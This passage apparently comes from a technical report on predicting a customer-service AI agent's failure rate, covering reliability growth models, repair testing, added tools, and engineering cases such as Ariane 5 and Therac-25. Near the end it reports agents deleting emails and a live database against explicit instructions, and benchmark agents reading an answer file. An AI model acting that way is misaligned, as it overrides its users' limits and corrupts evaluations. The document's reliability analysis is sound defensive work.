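The predicted failure rate was eight times too high for order-status questions, which would have done no harm, but about 14 times too low for refunds. Someone who had approved small refunds based on the first 9,500 tasks would have expected fewer than one failure in 500 refunds and got five. A prediction for large refunds based on the tasks done so far may also be much too low.

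A more similar class of task doesn't guarantee a better prediction. In the earlier example, the agent failed on one of 400 ordinary returns and four of 100 damage claims. Both are small refunds and use the same tools, yet a forecast for damage claims based on ordinary returns would have been one-sixteenth of the actual failure rate.

With only three classes, the shop can't tell how large the next error might be. If the new class were a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, it would have a one in four chance of being harder than all three. With $K$ old classes, the chance is $1/(K+1)$, so the shop would need 19 old classes to bring it down to 5%. The real chance is probably higher, because managers usually give an agent the easy work first.

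The shop can still get some use out of a link if it proceeds in this order:

1. Write down the link as a numerical forecast before anyone sees new results. For example, staff might predict that the agent will fail on large full returns no more than twice as often as on small ones.
2. Make the same kind of forecast for a class left out of the record, without using that class's failures to choose the method.
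3. Keep the link only if it predicts better than the pooled failure rate does, and widen the forecast by at least the largest error found.
4. Use the forecast to decide where to test first, and replace it with direct results as they arrive.

How the shop can estimate the agent's failure rate depends on the kind of large refund. Full returns, which made up 30 of last month's 48 large claims, are most like small returns, so the shop can start from the old failure rate if the same rules apply. For partial returns, clerks can rate the difficulty or count the steps, and the shop can check whether the ratings or counts would have predicted failures among small refunds with several items. For disputed deliveries, the shop has no comparable class to leave out and check a prediction against, so it needs to test the agent on them directly.

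The same applies wherever a rule that never affected the old tasks affects the new ones, such as the inspection rule in the example of the two agents. It also applies when the tolerable failure rate is smaller than the link's likely error. If the shop can accept failures on at most 1% of large refunds, a forecast of 0.5% that might be off by a factor of 14 can't establish whether the agent meets that limit.

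The clerks handled 250 large refunds during the months the log covers, and staff can run the agent on all of them in the test copy of the order system. If it makes no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.2%. Staff can get the other 50 refunds needed to reach 300 through shadow running, in which the agent processes new claims but the shop doesn't carry out its actions.

An average over 300 tests can hide a weakness on particular kinds of claim. If the tests matched last month's mix of claims, only about 38 would be disputed deliveries, and success on all 38 would put the upper bound on the failure rate for those claims at about 7.6%. The tests might include no claims from several accounts at one address, although these could make up as much as 4% of large refunds. If the agent failed on all of those, the upper figure for its whole use would rise from 0.43% to about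 0.82%. Until the shop has tested the agent on such claims, it can use ordinary code to send them to a clerk, so the agent doesn't handle them.

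## Projecting improvement with reliability growth models

Every estimate so far has assumed that the agent doesn't change. But engineers change it in response to failures, and if their changes work, the old failure rate is too high an estimate for the months ahead. Reliability growth models use past failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate has been falling, then extend the trend. The shop's managers would like to use one to argue that the 1% failure rate for refunds is already out of date.

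The method comes from hardware testing. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces it to Duane, who reported in 1964 that a plot of total failures against total testing time, both on logarithmic scales, formed a straight line for aircraft accessories under development. American weapons programmes have traditionally used a cycle called test, analyse and fix. Testers find a failure, engineers trace its cause and change the design, and testers then check that the change has removed the failure without causing new ones. Frequent causes of failure tend to show up first, so early fixes usually bring the largest gains.

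### Five formulas for a falling failure rate

Jelinski and Moranda proposed one of the simplest models for software. A program starts with $N$ faults, each fault causes failures at the same rate $\phi$, and programmers remove a fault perfectly as soon as it has caused a failure. After $i$ fixes, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \phi\,(N-i).$$

Every fix therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) contrasts this with a later model by Littlewood, in which the reductions get smaller over time. Littlewood's model is more realistic, because a fault that has survived a lot of use probably rarely causes failures.

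The Goel–Okumoto model treats the number of faults as uncertain, with an average of $a$. If $b$ is the rate at which each fault comes to light, the expected number of failures by time $t$ and the failure rate at that time are

$$m(t)=a\left(1-e^{-bt}\right),\qquad \lambda(t)=ab\,e^{-bt}.$$

The total number of failures can't grow much beyond $a$, so the rate soon falls almost to zero. Engineers usually measure $t$ in hours of operation, but for an agent they could count tasks.

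In the Musa–Okumoto model, each failure and fix lowers the rate by about the same percentage instead of the same amount. With a starting rate of $\lambda_0$ and a constant $\theta$ for the size of the reduction,

$$m(t)=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left(1+\lambda_0\theta t\right),\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\theta t}.$$

This model sets no upper limit on the number of failures, and the failure rate falls much more slowly. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which applies growth models to outages of machine-learning services, notes that the model allows for later fixes having less effect and for some functions running more often than others.

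Littlewood and Verrall's model allows for fixes that raise the failure rate. After each fix, the model draws a new failure rate from a gamma distribution. The rate before the $i$th failure has shape $\alpha$ and mean $\alpha/\psi(i)$, where $\psi(i)$ grows with the number of fixes, often as $\beta_0+\beta_1 i$. The mean rate therefore falls, but any single draw can be higher than the one before. If $\alpha$ is 2 and a fix raises $\psi$ by 10%, there is a 46% chance that the failure rate goes up.

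Crow turned Duane's straight line into a statistical model, which the American military uses widely and calls the power law:

$$\lambda(T)=c\,\beta\,T^{\beta-1}.$$

Here $T$ is the total time on test and $c$ sets the scale. The failure rate falls if $\beta$ is below 1 and stays constant if $\beta$ equals 1. The National Research Council points out that the formula shows reliability improving smoothly even while testers run an unchanged system, whereas real improvement comes in steps, when engineers change the system.

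Most growth models assume that every fix is perfect, or average out the setbacks to show the long-term trend. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a serious weakness for safety-critical software because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They wrote that adding a parameter for fixes that change nothing is fairly easy, but modeling a fix that introduces a new fault is much harder.

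### Curves that agree on the past

The choice of formula can determine the forecast. Suppose that engineers have tested a program for 200 hours and fitted a Goel–Okumoto curve with 100 faults and a rate of 0.01 per hour for each fault. At 200 hours, the curve gives about 86 failures so far and a current rate of 0.135 failures per hour. A Musa–Okumoto curve with $\lambda_0=2.84$ and $\theta=0.0352$ and a power law with $\beta=0.313$ both give the same two figures, but the three forecasts soon diverge.

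| Hours of testing | Goel–Okumoto, failures per hour | Musa–Okumoto, failures per hour | Power law, failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.102 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.028 | 0.045 |

At 1,000 hours, the Musa–Okumoto rate is about 600 times the Goel–Okumoto rate. Between 200 and 1,000 hours, Goel–Okumoto predicts about 14 more failures, Musa–Okumoto about 45 and the power law about 57. The Goel–Okumoto forecast is so low because, under that model, nearly all of the 100 faults will be gone by 1,000 hours.

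The timing of the earlier failures helps somewhat in choosing between the models. Goel–Okumoto gives about 39 failures in the first 50 hours and Musa–Okumoto about 51, while such counts typically vary by six or seven by chance. But a curve that fits the past slightly better doesn't necessarily predict the future better, and with fewer failures the difference between the models would be too small to distinguish from chance.

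The shop has recorded only 12 failures. Suppose that its engineers changed the agent after each one, and that eight came in the first 5,000 tasks and four in the next 5,000. The observed failure rate halved, but even if the agent had not improved, there would be about a one in five chance that at least eight of the 12 failures fell in the first half. The next table compares a constant failure rate with two growth curves fitted to the totals at 5,000 and 10,000 tasks.

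| Assumption | Failures expected in the next 10,000 tasks | Failures expected in the next 40,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 12 | 48 |
| Power law | 6 | 19 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 3 | 4 |

The log can't show which row is right. It provides even less evidence about refunds, because an unchanging agent would typically produce a three-two split of five failures. The shop would also have to check that the mix of tasks stayed the same, since fewer refunds in the second half would lower the failure count even if the engineers had improved nothing.

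A fitted curve can predict an improvement that hasn't begun. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a curve to 14 days of failures from an IBM system. The curve's failure rate was still rising when the data ended. When Huynh extended the curve to 21 days without refitting it, the rate began to fall at about day 14.6, half a day after the last observation. Huynh notes that the curve does have this turning point, but that this doesn't establish that the data support a turning point.

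Statistical tests for such turning points may not help much either. Huynh evaluated one procedure on 200 simulated failure histories of a difficult kind. It gave a definite number of turning points in only 22 cases, and the number was wrong in 11 of those 22.

### Checking forecasts as failures arrive

Littlewood and Strigini held that no growth model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a given program. They credited Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) with largely solving this problem by testing the models on the program's own failures. After each failure, an engineer fits several models to the data so far and uses each one to forecast how long the program will run before it fails again. When the next failure occurs, the engineer records how accurate each forecast was and repeats the process, so each forecast is tested only against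 data that was not used to make it.

A single forecast is hard to judge because the time to the next failure varies a great deal by chance. But the engineer can calculate how surprising each outcome was. If $F_i(t)$ is the forecast probability that the next failure comes within time $t$, and it actually comes after $t_i$, then

$$u_i=F_i(t_i).$$

Suppose a model forecasts an average of 1,000 tasks until the shop's next failure, with the same risk on each task, and the agent fails after 105. Then $u$ is about 0.10, meaning the model gave a 10% chance of a gap that short. If a model's forecasts are right, its values of $u$ will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A u-plot plots, for each number from 0 to 1, the fraction of the $u$ values below it. If the values are evenly spread, the curve should follow the diagonal. Too many small values put the curve above the diagonal and show that failures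 have been arriving sooner than the model forecast.

Opposite errors can cancel out in a u-plot, for instance if a model is too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later. The engineer should therefore look at the order of the values too, and can compare two models directly by their prequential likelihood. This multiplies together the probability densities, $f_i$, that a model gave to the gaps that actually occurred:

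$$PL=\prod_i f_i(t_i).$$

If one model forecasts an average gap of 1,000 tasks and another forecasts 2,000, a gap of 800 favors the first model by a factor of 1.34. That is weak evidence, but twelve such gaps would favor it by a factor of about 34.

Brocklehurst and colleagues showed how to use the u-plot to correct a model's forecasts, which they called recalibration. If gaps with a forecast probability of 10% have occurred 30% of the time, the engineer replaces 10% with 30% in later forecasts. The corrected forecast is $G(F_i(t))$, where $G$ is a smoothed version of the u-plot from earlier forecasts. They found that this usually improved the forecasts. The correction only works if the model's errors stay similar, so the engineer has to test the corrected forecasts on new failures in the same way.

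These checks supported a fairly favorable view of growth models for modest levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could often predict such levels accurately and could know when to trust the predictions. They cited industrial experience in which later operation had confirmed predictions made from testing.

However, the checks come too late for the shop. Fitting a model takes several failures, so a log with 12 leaves perhaps six or seven forecasts to judge. Good forecasts of each next failure also wouldn't prove that the model can forecast a year ahead. The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto curves in the earlier example would make nearly identical forecasts at 200 hours and very different ones for 1,000 hours.

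### Why improvement slows down

Littlewood and Strigini also applied a growth model to a case where fixing went well. Using failures from the testing of a military-style command and control system, they estimated the average time to the next failure at ten points. The last column of the table, calculated from their elapsed times, gives the average gap over the ten failures that followed each estimate.

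| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Total time divided by estimate | Average of the next ten gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 | 371 |
| 50 | 10,089 | 375 | 27 | 247 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 | 32 | 363 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 | 438 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 | 879 |
| 90 | 29,361 | 617 | 48 | 1,265 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 | 740 |
| 110 | 49,416 | 842 | 59 | 707 |
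| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 | 1,788 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 | |

The system kept improving, but each improvement took more testing than the last. From the 40th failure to the 130th, total running time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. On this trend, total running time would have to nearly quadruple to double the time between failures.

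The model's estimates were reasonably good. Later gaps between failures averaged between two-thirds and about twice the estimate, and chance alone typically moves an average of ten gaps by about a third. In three of the later stretches, the system did clearly better than estimated, which is a safer error than the reverse. However, the forecasts extended only ten failures ahead, and the engineers were testing the same system throughout.

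Improvement slows because faults differ in how often they cause failures. Engineers find and fix the faults that cause failures most often early on. The program then fails less often, so the next fault takes longer to find, and removing it lowers the failure rate by less. In Adams's study of IBM products, the rarest faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing one of them from a program that fails once a year would lower its failure rate by 0.02%.

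Fixes can also stop helping. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from Adams that the reliability of some large systems levelled off after a long history of fixes, because a further fix was as likely to make things worse as better. A curve that keeps falling would underestimate the failure rate of such a system, and the Goel–Okumoto curve would underestimate it the most.

### When testing is easier than real use

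Growth models also assume that conditions stay the same while the system improves, and this assumption matters even more for a wider role. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test at low temperatures, fixing the faults they find. When they then test it at high temperatures, it may fail more often than before, even though it has fewer faults. Littlewood raised the same objection to carrying predictions about software from one environment to another. He and Strigini explained that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on a program. The shop's agent may have improved steadily on small refunds, but that trend contains no information about large ones.

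American weapons programmes have often faced this problem. Engineers improve a system during development tests, and the military then tries it under realistic conditions in an operational test. Development tests were often too optimistic in a comparison of 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. Each system had results from both kinds of test on the same measure at about the same time. The National Research Council reports that operational tests tend to give considerably lower reliability. It suggests that this is because development tests use highly trained operators, leave out the enemy, follow a script that the operators often know, and simulate some of the system's functions.

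One vehicle with a turret shows how much test conditions can matter. In the development test, the vehicle stood still and ran on power from the base while the contractor's technicians operated it, and the turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. When analysts reweighted the results to match the planned missions, much as the shop reweighted its task classes, the turret's share rose to 23.9%. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicles on their own power and the turret accounted for 60.4%, so reweighting had captured less than a third of the increase.

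According to the National Research Council, half of the 52 major systems that the Pentagon's testing office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds. The office judged 30% unsuitable for service, but the military cancelled none of them.

These figures don't measure the error of growth models, because a system can miss its target for many other reasons. Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, blamed a lack of engineering expertise and the reforms of the mid-1990s, which abolished sets of military standards and led to severe staff cuts. In operational tests, the share of major systems that met their requirements fell from 41% in 1985–1990 to 20% in 1996–2000. Poor early design probably explains much of the record, but the gap between the two kinds of test is strong evidence that improvement under easy conditions can give a false impression of how a system will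 perform in service.

The National Research Council accepted growth models for planning tests early in development and, if engineers check the assumptions, for tracking current reliability. It opposed using them to forecast without thorough validation, and expected that validation would regularly show the models can't predict beyond "the very near future". It also recommended that decision-makers compare several models wherever the assumptions are in doubt.

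People still use the models for long forecasts, the use for which the National Research Council found the least support. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a version of the power law to relate the failure rate of driverless cars to the miles they have driven, as part of estimating when such cars will be ready.

Even deciding whether driverless cars have been improving can be difficult. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed the 479 times that test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simplest statistical model allows, and after correcting for this, Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. Cruise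 and Pony AI still showed improvement, and Zoox showed no trend.

An earlier analysis by Min and colleagues, which followed individual vehicles, was more favorable to Waymo. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes it as finding that both Waymo and Cruise were becoming more reliable. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) also notes that growth-model results for Waymo's cars depend on the model used. The shop would be looking for a similar trend with 12 failures instead of several hundred.

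### Whether fixing an agent removes a fault

Reliability growth models treat a program after a fix as the old program with one fewer fault. They can do this because a fix in conventional software usually changes a few lines of code, and most requests never run those lines. An agent built on a language model has nothing quite like a faulty line. Its engineers may add an instruction to its prompt, restrict what it is allowed to do, or replace the model.

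Pan and colleagues propose treating retraining, revised policies and tighter permissions as repairs, so that engineers can keep using growth models. They also hold that evidence is no longer valid once the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. These two positions are hard to combine. Fitting a growth curve requires failure data from before and after each repair, but if the repair was a new model, the earlier failures came from a different agent. How much of the old trend still applies depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the repair can affect.

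Engineers first need something to count in place of faults. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups an agent's failures by their remedy. Two incidents belong together if the same specific mechanism would have detected or prevented both, and general advice such as telling the agent to reason better doesn't qualify. In the earlier example, four of the shop's five failed refunds were for goods customers said had arrived damaged. If one check, such as requiring a photograph of the damage, would have stopped all four, the shop can treat them as one problem. If each needed a different remedy, the shop has four problems, and fixing one is little evidence that the others won't recur.

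Some repairs to agents resemble the removal of a single fault. *FIRE* (2026) describes rules that engineers derived from observed failures of agents working on the command line. Each rule applies only to certain tasks and intervenes only when the agent's actions reach a state that preceded earlier failures. On 14 tasks where the rules applied, a mid-priced model with the rules performed in the same range as a more expensive model without them, at about half the cost. Because such a rule doesn't affect other tasks, it is at least plausible for a growth model to treat it as removing one fault.

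A new instruction in the prompt can affect far more than the failure it addresses. *PFAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing power grids that turns verified failures into prompt rules for all its later sessions. The rule may prevent the failure from recurring, but the agent now reads it on every task, including those it already did well.

The shop can estimate how much a fix would help by using a second type of growth model from the American military, in which engineers estimate what fraction of each kind of failure a fix will prevent. Suppose the shop expects a new instruction about damaged goods to prevent 80% of those failures. In a log like the old one, it would prevent about three of the four, and the failure rate for refunds would fall from 1% to about 0.36%. The National Research Council warns that such estimates are too optimistic if they ignore kinds of failure that nobody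 has seen yet, and that the fraction itself is often a matter of judgement.

Now suppose the instruction also confuses the agent on one order-status question in 2,000. That would add four failures over the 8,000 questions, more than the fix prevented. The shop might not notice, because with an average of four failures per 8,000 questions, chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in twenty. Someone who looked only at refunds would count the fix as a success.

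Some evidence suggests that changes often break things that used to work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten AI models long chains of requests to modify software. In nearly half of the chains that failed, the agent first failed by breaking behaviour it wasn't asked to change. The study covers code written by agents, so it doesn't measure how often a new prompt harms an agent. But it is directly relevant to the shop if its engineers let a coding agent repair the software around the customer-service agent.

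Replacing the model is the change that least resembles removing a fault. Old failures may disappear, and new ones may appear in any task class. The Littlewood–Verrall model fits this best because it draws a new failure rate after every change, but it still assumes that the average rate falls as changes accumulate. Suppliers choose their new models for many reasons other than how well they handle one shop's refunds. Rabanser and colleagues found only moderate gains in reliability over time in simulated customer service, so the shop shouldn't assume that each new model will bring a large gain.

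An agent can also improve at one thing and not at another. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent that conducts interviews and measured nine kinds of failure each month, adjusting for differences between reviewers. Only the trend in how the agent structured conversations remained statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing nine trends at once. Four kinds of failure, including mishandled interruptions, showed no trend. A single growth curve for all failures would have hidden these differences, and the same could happen if the shop pooled order-status questions with refunds.

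### Testing a repair

The shop can learn more from testing each repair than from fitting a curve. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a suitable design for coding agents. For each of five past failures, it uses two copies of the project, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added, and a task that had triggered the failure can run in both. It also repeats two of the scenarios on older models and on another company's agent, to check whether a failure had stopped because of a better model rather than the fix.

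The shop's engineers could do the same with the five failed refunds in the test copy of the order system. They should run each one several times with and without the new instruction, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by chance. They should also rerun a large sample of tasks that the agent used to get right, drawn from every class, because the prompt change could break some of them without anyone noticing.

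Success on the old failures would still show only that the repair works on cases the engineers had already seen when they wrote it. They need new claims for evidence about how the agent will handle future customers. To show with 95% confidence that it now fails on fewer than 4% of damage claims, its old rate, they would need 74 new claims with no failures. To show that it fails on fewer than 0.8%, the rate implied by the 80% estimate, they would need about 370.

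Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for safety-critical software. They thought the only way to gain confidence that a fix had done no harm was to run the program for a long time afterwards without failure. The managers can use a growth curve to plan how much testing to pay for, but the decision about refunds should rest on the current version's record, without counting future improvements.

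This gives the shop a reason to change the agent less often. If its engineers alter the prompt after every 500 refunds, no version will handle more than 500, and even a perfect record would leave the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.6%. That would be true even if each change improved the agent.

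## Adding tools and permissions or changing the surroundings

Under the managers' second proposal, the agent would send refunds through the payment tool, bypassing the order system that has checked its entries until now. The log accurately records 10,000 tasks, but the agent and the order system did those tasks together, and the failure counts don't show how much of the success was due to each.

Old surroundings can produce a good record in two ways. They can prevent the conditions that trigger a fault, or they can catch an error before it does harm. If the agent makes an error on a fraction $e$ of tasks and the surroundings catch a fraction $c$ of those errors, the observed failure rate is

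$$p=e\,(1-c).$$

A log of final outcomes gives $p$ but neither $e$ nor $c$. Suppose the order system rejected 15 of the agent's 500 refund entries because they named the wrong order or exceeded the price paid, and the agent then corrected them. The log counts those 15 as successes and only five other refunds as failures, a rate of 1%. With a payment tool that made no such checks, all 20 would have failed, a rate of 4%.

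### Three engineering cases

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, attribute most computer-related accidents to mistakes in the requirements, such as mishandled environmental conditions, rather than to coding errors. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is an example. Its inertial reference system, which measures orientation and movement, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the aerospace reporter Furniss, that system had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. Based on that record, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure was about 5% for another Ariane 4 launch, but it was practically certain to fail on Ariane 5's flight path.

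The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a routine that aligned its inertial reference system before lift-off. The routine kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, although it served no purpose then on Ariane 5. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format with a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path had always kept the number below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier.

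The hidden condition was Ariane 4's flight path. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but they protected only four because they believed that physical limits or large safety margins made an error impossible in the other three. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had checked this belief against flight data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

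A ground test that fed the unit simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault. Engineers simulated complete flights many times, but they used a software stand-in for the unit, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified.

The clock drift in the Patriot battery at Dhahran had also been harmless in the old use, but the new use made the resulting error larger because the battery ran for longer and its targets flew faster. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, reports that the area where the radar looked for its target was off by 55 metres after 8 hours of running, 137 after 20 hours and 687 after 100 hours. Beyond about 20 hours, the target was outside that area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The error also grew with the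 target's speed, and Scuds flew about 2.5 times as fast as the aircraft the designers had in mind.

The hidden condition was that operators restarted the system often, which reset the clock. Two weeks before the attack, the US Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and the system would lose its target. Army officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They warned operators about "very long run times" without giving a number, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack. An endurance test as long as the operators' actual runs would have exposed the fault, but the Army ran one only afterwards.

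The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson and Turner reconstructed them from lawsuits and regulators' files. The manufacturer's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that could stop the beam. That hardware had caught errors rather than prevented them. The Therac-25 reused some of the Therac-20's software routines but relied more on software for the functions the hardware had performed.

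One of those routines contained a serious fault. If an operator corrected the treatment type and finished editing within about eight seconds, the software could miss the change and deliver the beam with mismatched settings. Staff at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the fault caused an accident there. By then, the operator had become fast at typing through practice.

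The Therac-20 had the same software fault. Leveson and Turner describe how Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that new classes of students kept blowing fuses on the machine, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to the fault, which certain editing sequences triggered. The protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so the software's repeated failures would have appeared in a count of blown fuses but not in a count of injured patients.

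The hardware protections were therefore the hidden condition. The manufacturer could have found the fault by investigating blown fuses before removing those protections, or by testing the software without them while someone edited quickly. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and gave an unjustified estimate of four in a billion for the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode. When users asked about 2,700 hours of software testing, the quality assurance manager explained that this meant "2,700 hours of use". After the accidents, the manufacturer added a hardware circuit that stops the beam independently of the software.

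These cases show how a good record can mislead, but not how often it does, because nobody holds an inquiry when reused software works.

### How agents respond to altered surroundings

Rabanser and colleagues measured how sensitive agents are to changes in their surroundings. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files. They ran each task five times under normal conditions, then tried three kinds of change:

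- **Tool faults:** One tool call in five ran into a fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a limit on the number of requests.
- **Altered interfaces:** Fields and parameters had new names, times appeared as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00, and responses had a different structure.
- **Reworded instructions:** GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways with the same meaning, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

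For each change, a model's score is its accuracy under that change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The next table summarizes the per-model results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Change | Lowest of 15 models | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered interfaces | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

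Most models handled broken tools better than carelessly typed requests. Rewording caused pronounced losses on GAIA, but most leading models lost little on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding does less damage when only a few sequences of tool calls make sense, which is encouraging for an agent as narrow as the shop's.

These scores are too coarse for the shop, though. If its agent kept 99% of its accuracy with a new interface, the failure rate would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%, more than nine times as high. A benchmark with 26 airline tasks can't reliably detect a loss that small.

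The fault test was also milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so the agent sees a fault on only about 2% of calls. A call that fails in this test also never takes effect, so retrying it is safe. A real payment service might send the money and then time out before confirming, and an agent that retried would pay the customer twice.

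Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in use. For example, they didn't test moving to a new version of a tool's interface, and used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark. None of the three changes they tested gave an agent an additional tool.

The Princeton team's own experiment also had hidden conditions. When the team audited its software for GAIA, it found that agents had access to a file containing the correct answers and often went straight to websites that hosted them. A missing software component also made the agents fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet. The team reports fixing these problems before the final results, but until then some of the successes and failures had been due to the agents' surroundings.

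### What happens when an agent gets another tool

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) isolates the effect of one extra tool by comparing six models on 500 questions in ten domains, with and without a related tool that the questions don't require. Adding the tool cut the share of questions the models answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Calling the unneeded tool doesn't explain the drop, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller model, used it in just 7.8% of trials, yet answered only 23.4% of the questions, compared with 99.4% when the tool was absent.

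A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, but the models then used the tool somewhat less when they needed it. A successful tool call earlier in the conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 answers lost when the extra tool was added, but the models lost 232 others that they had still given with that tool. An average would show only the net gain of 178 answers.

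Adding tools doesn't always hurt performance. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 performed fairly steadily as the number of tools grew from ten to their technical limits, which were 128 tools for GPT-4.1 and about 50 for Qwen3. In *InData* (2025), which tests data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only those in the known solution, while smaller models did worse.

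Other experiments found problems with larger tool collections. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 didn't reliably help and sometimes reduced accuracy, which it attributes to near-identical tools crowding out the right one. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025) found that agents chose the wrong tool more often in the domains with the largest tool sets, though those domains may have been harder for other reasons.

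These results are consistent with each other if the similarity of the extra tools matters more than their number. The extra tools in *ToolDreamer* were irrelevant and chosen at random, whereas the extra tool in *When Tools Get in the Way* was related to the question. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different models and tasks. But the shop's payment tool does nearly the same job as the refund entry it would be added alongside, so tests with irrelevant tools offer the shop little reassurance.

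### Why a new tool affects every old task

The payment tool adds one row, for large refunds, to the shop's operational profile, but the agent would also have the tool while answering questions about orders. In the log, the agent could look up an order, change an address, enter a refund or send a reply, but not send money. If a task consists of five actions chosen from those four, there are $4^5$, or 1,024, possible sequences. Adding payment as a fifth option raises the total to 3,125, and about two-thirds of those sequences include at least one payment. Most of the sequences with a payment make no sense and the agent would probably never try them, but the log contains no evidence about any of them.

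The shop therefore can't use the 8,000 order-status questions to estimate how often the agent would make an unwanted payment while answering one. If it did so once in 1,000 questions, the same volume would add about eight failures to the four in the log. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the shop would need the agent to answer about 3,000 order-status questions with the payment tool available and make no unwanted payments.

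A new tool can also change the effect of an old action. If an agent enters the wrong email address in a customer's record, messages may go to the wrong person. Once the agent has a payment tool that uses that address to identify the recipient, the same mistake can send money to a stranger.

### Agents that failed outside a test

A trial on a small amount of data can mislead. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it started deleting emails anyway and ignored her messages to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it there. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same workflow had worked in a test inbox for weeks.

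Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room for more, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The cause isn't certain, though. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

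If Yue's explanation is right, the hidden condition was the size of the test inbox. More weeks of testing there wouldn't have exposed the problem, but a trial on a full-size copy of the real inbox could have. Her safeguard was only a sentence in the conversation, which the agent could lose. Ordinary code that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have worked even if the agent lost her instruction.

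In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues argue, in hindsight, that testing whether the agent still obeyed the ban when the instructions were reworded would have revealed the weakness beforehand, but they didn't run such a test on Replit's assistant. The incident is better evidence about safeguards than about extrapolating from a record, because an agent without permission to delete a live database can't do so, however it interprets its instructions.

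### Checking the new configuration

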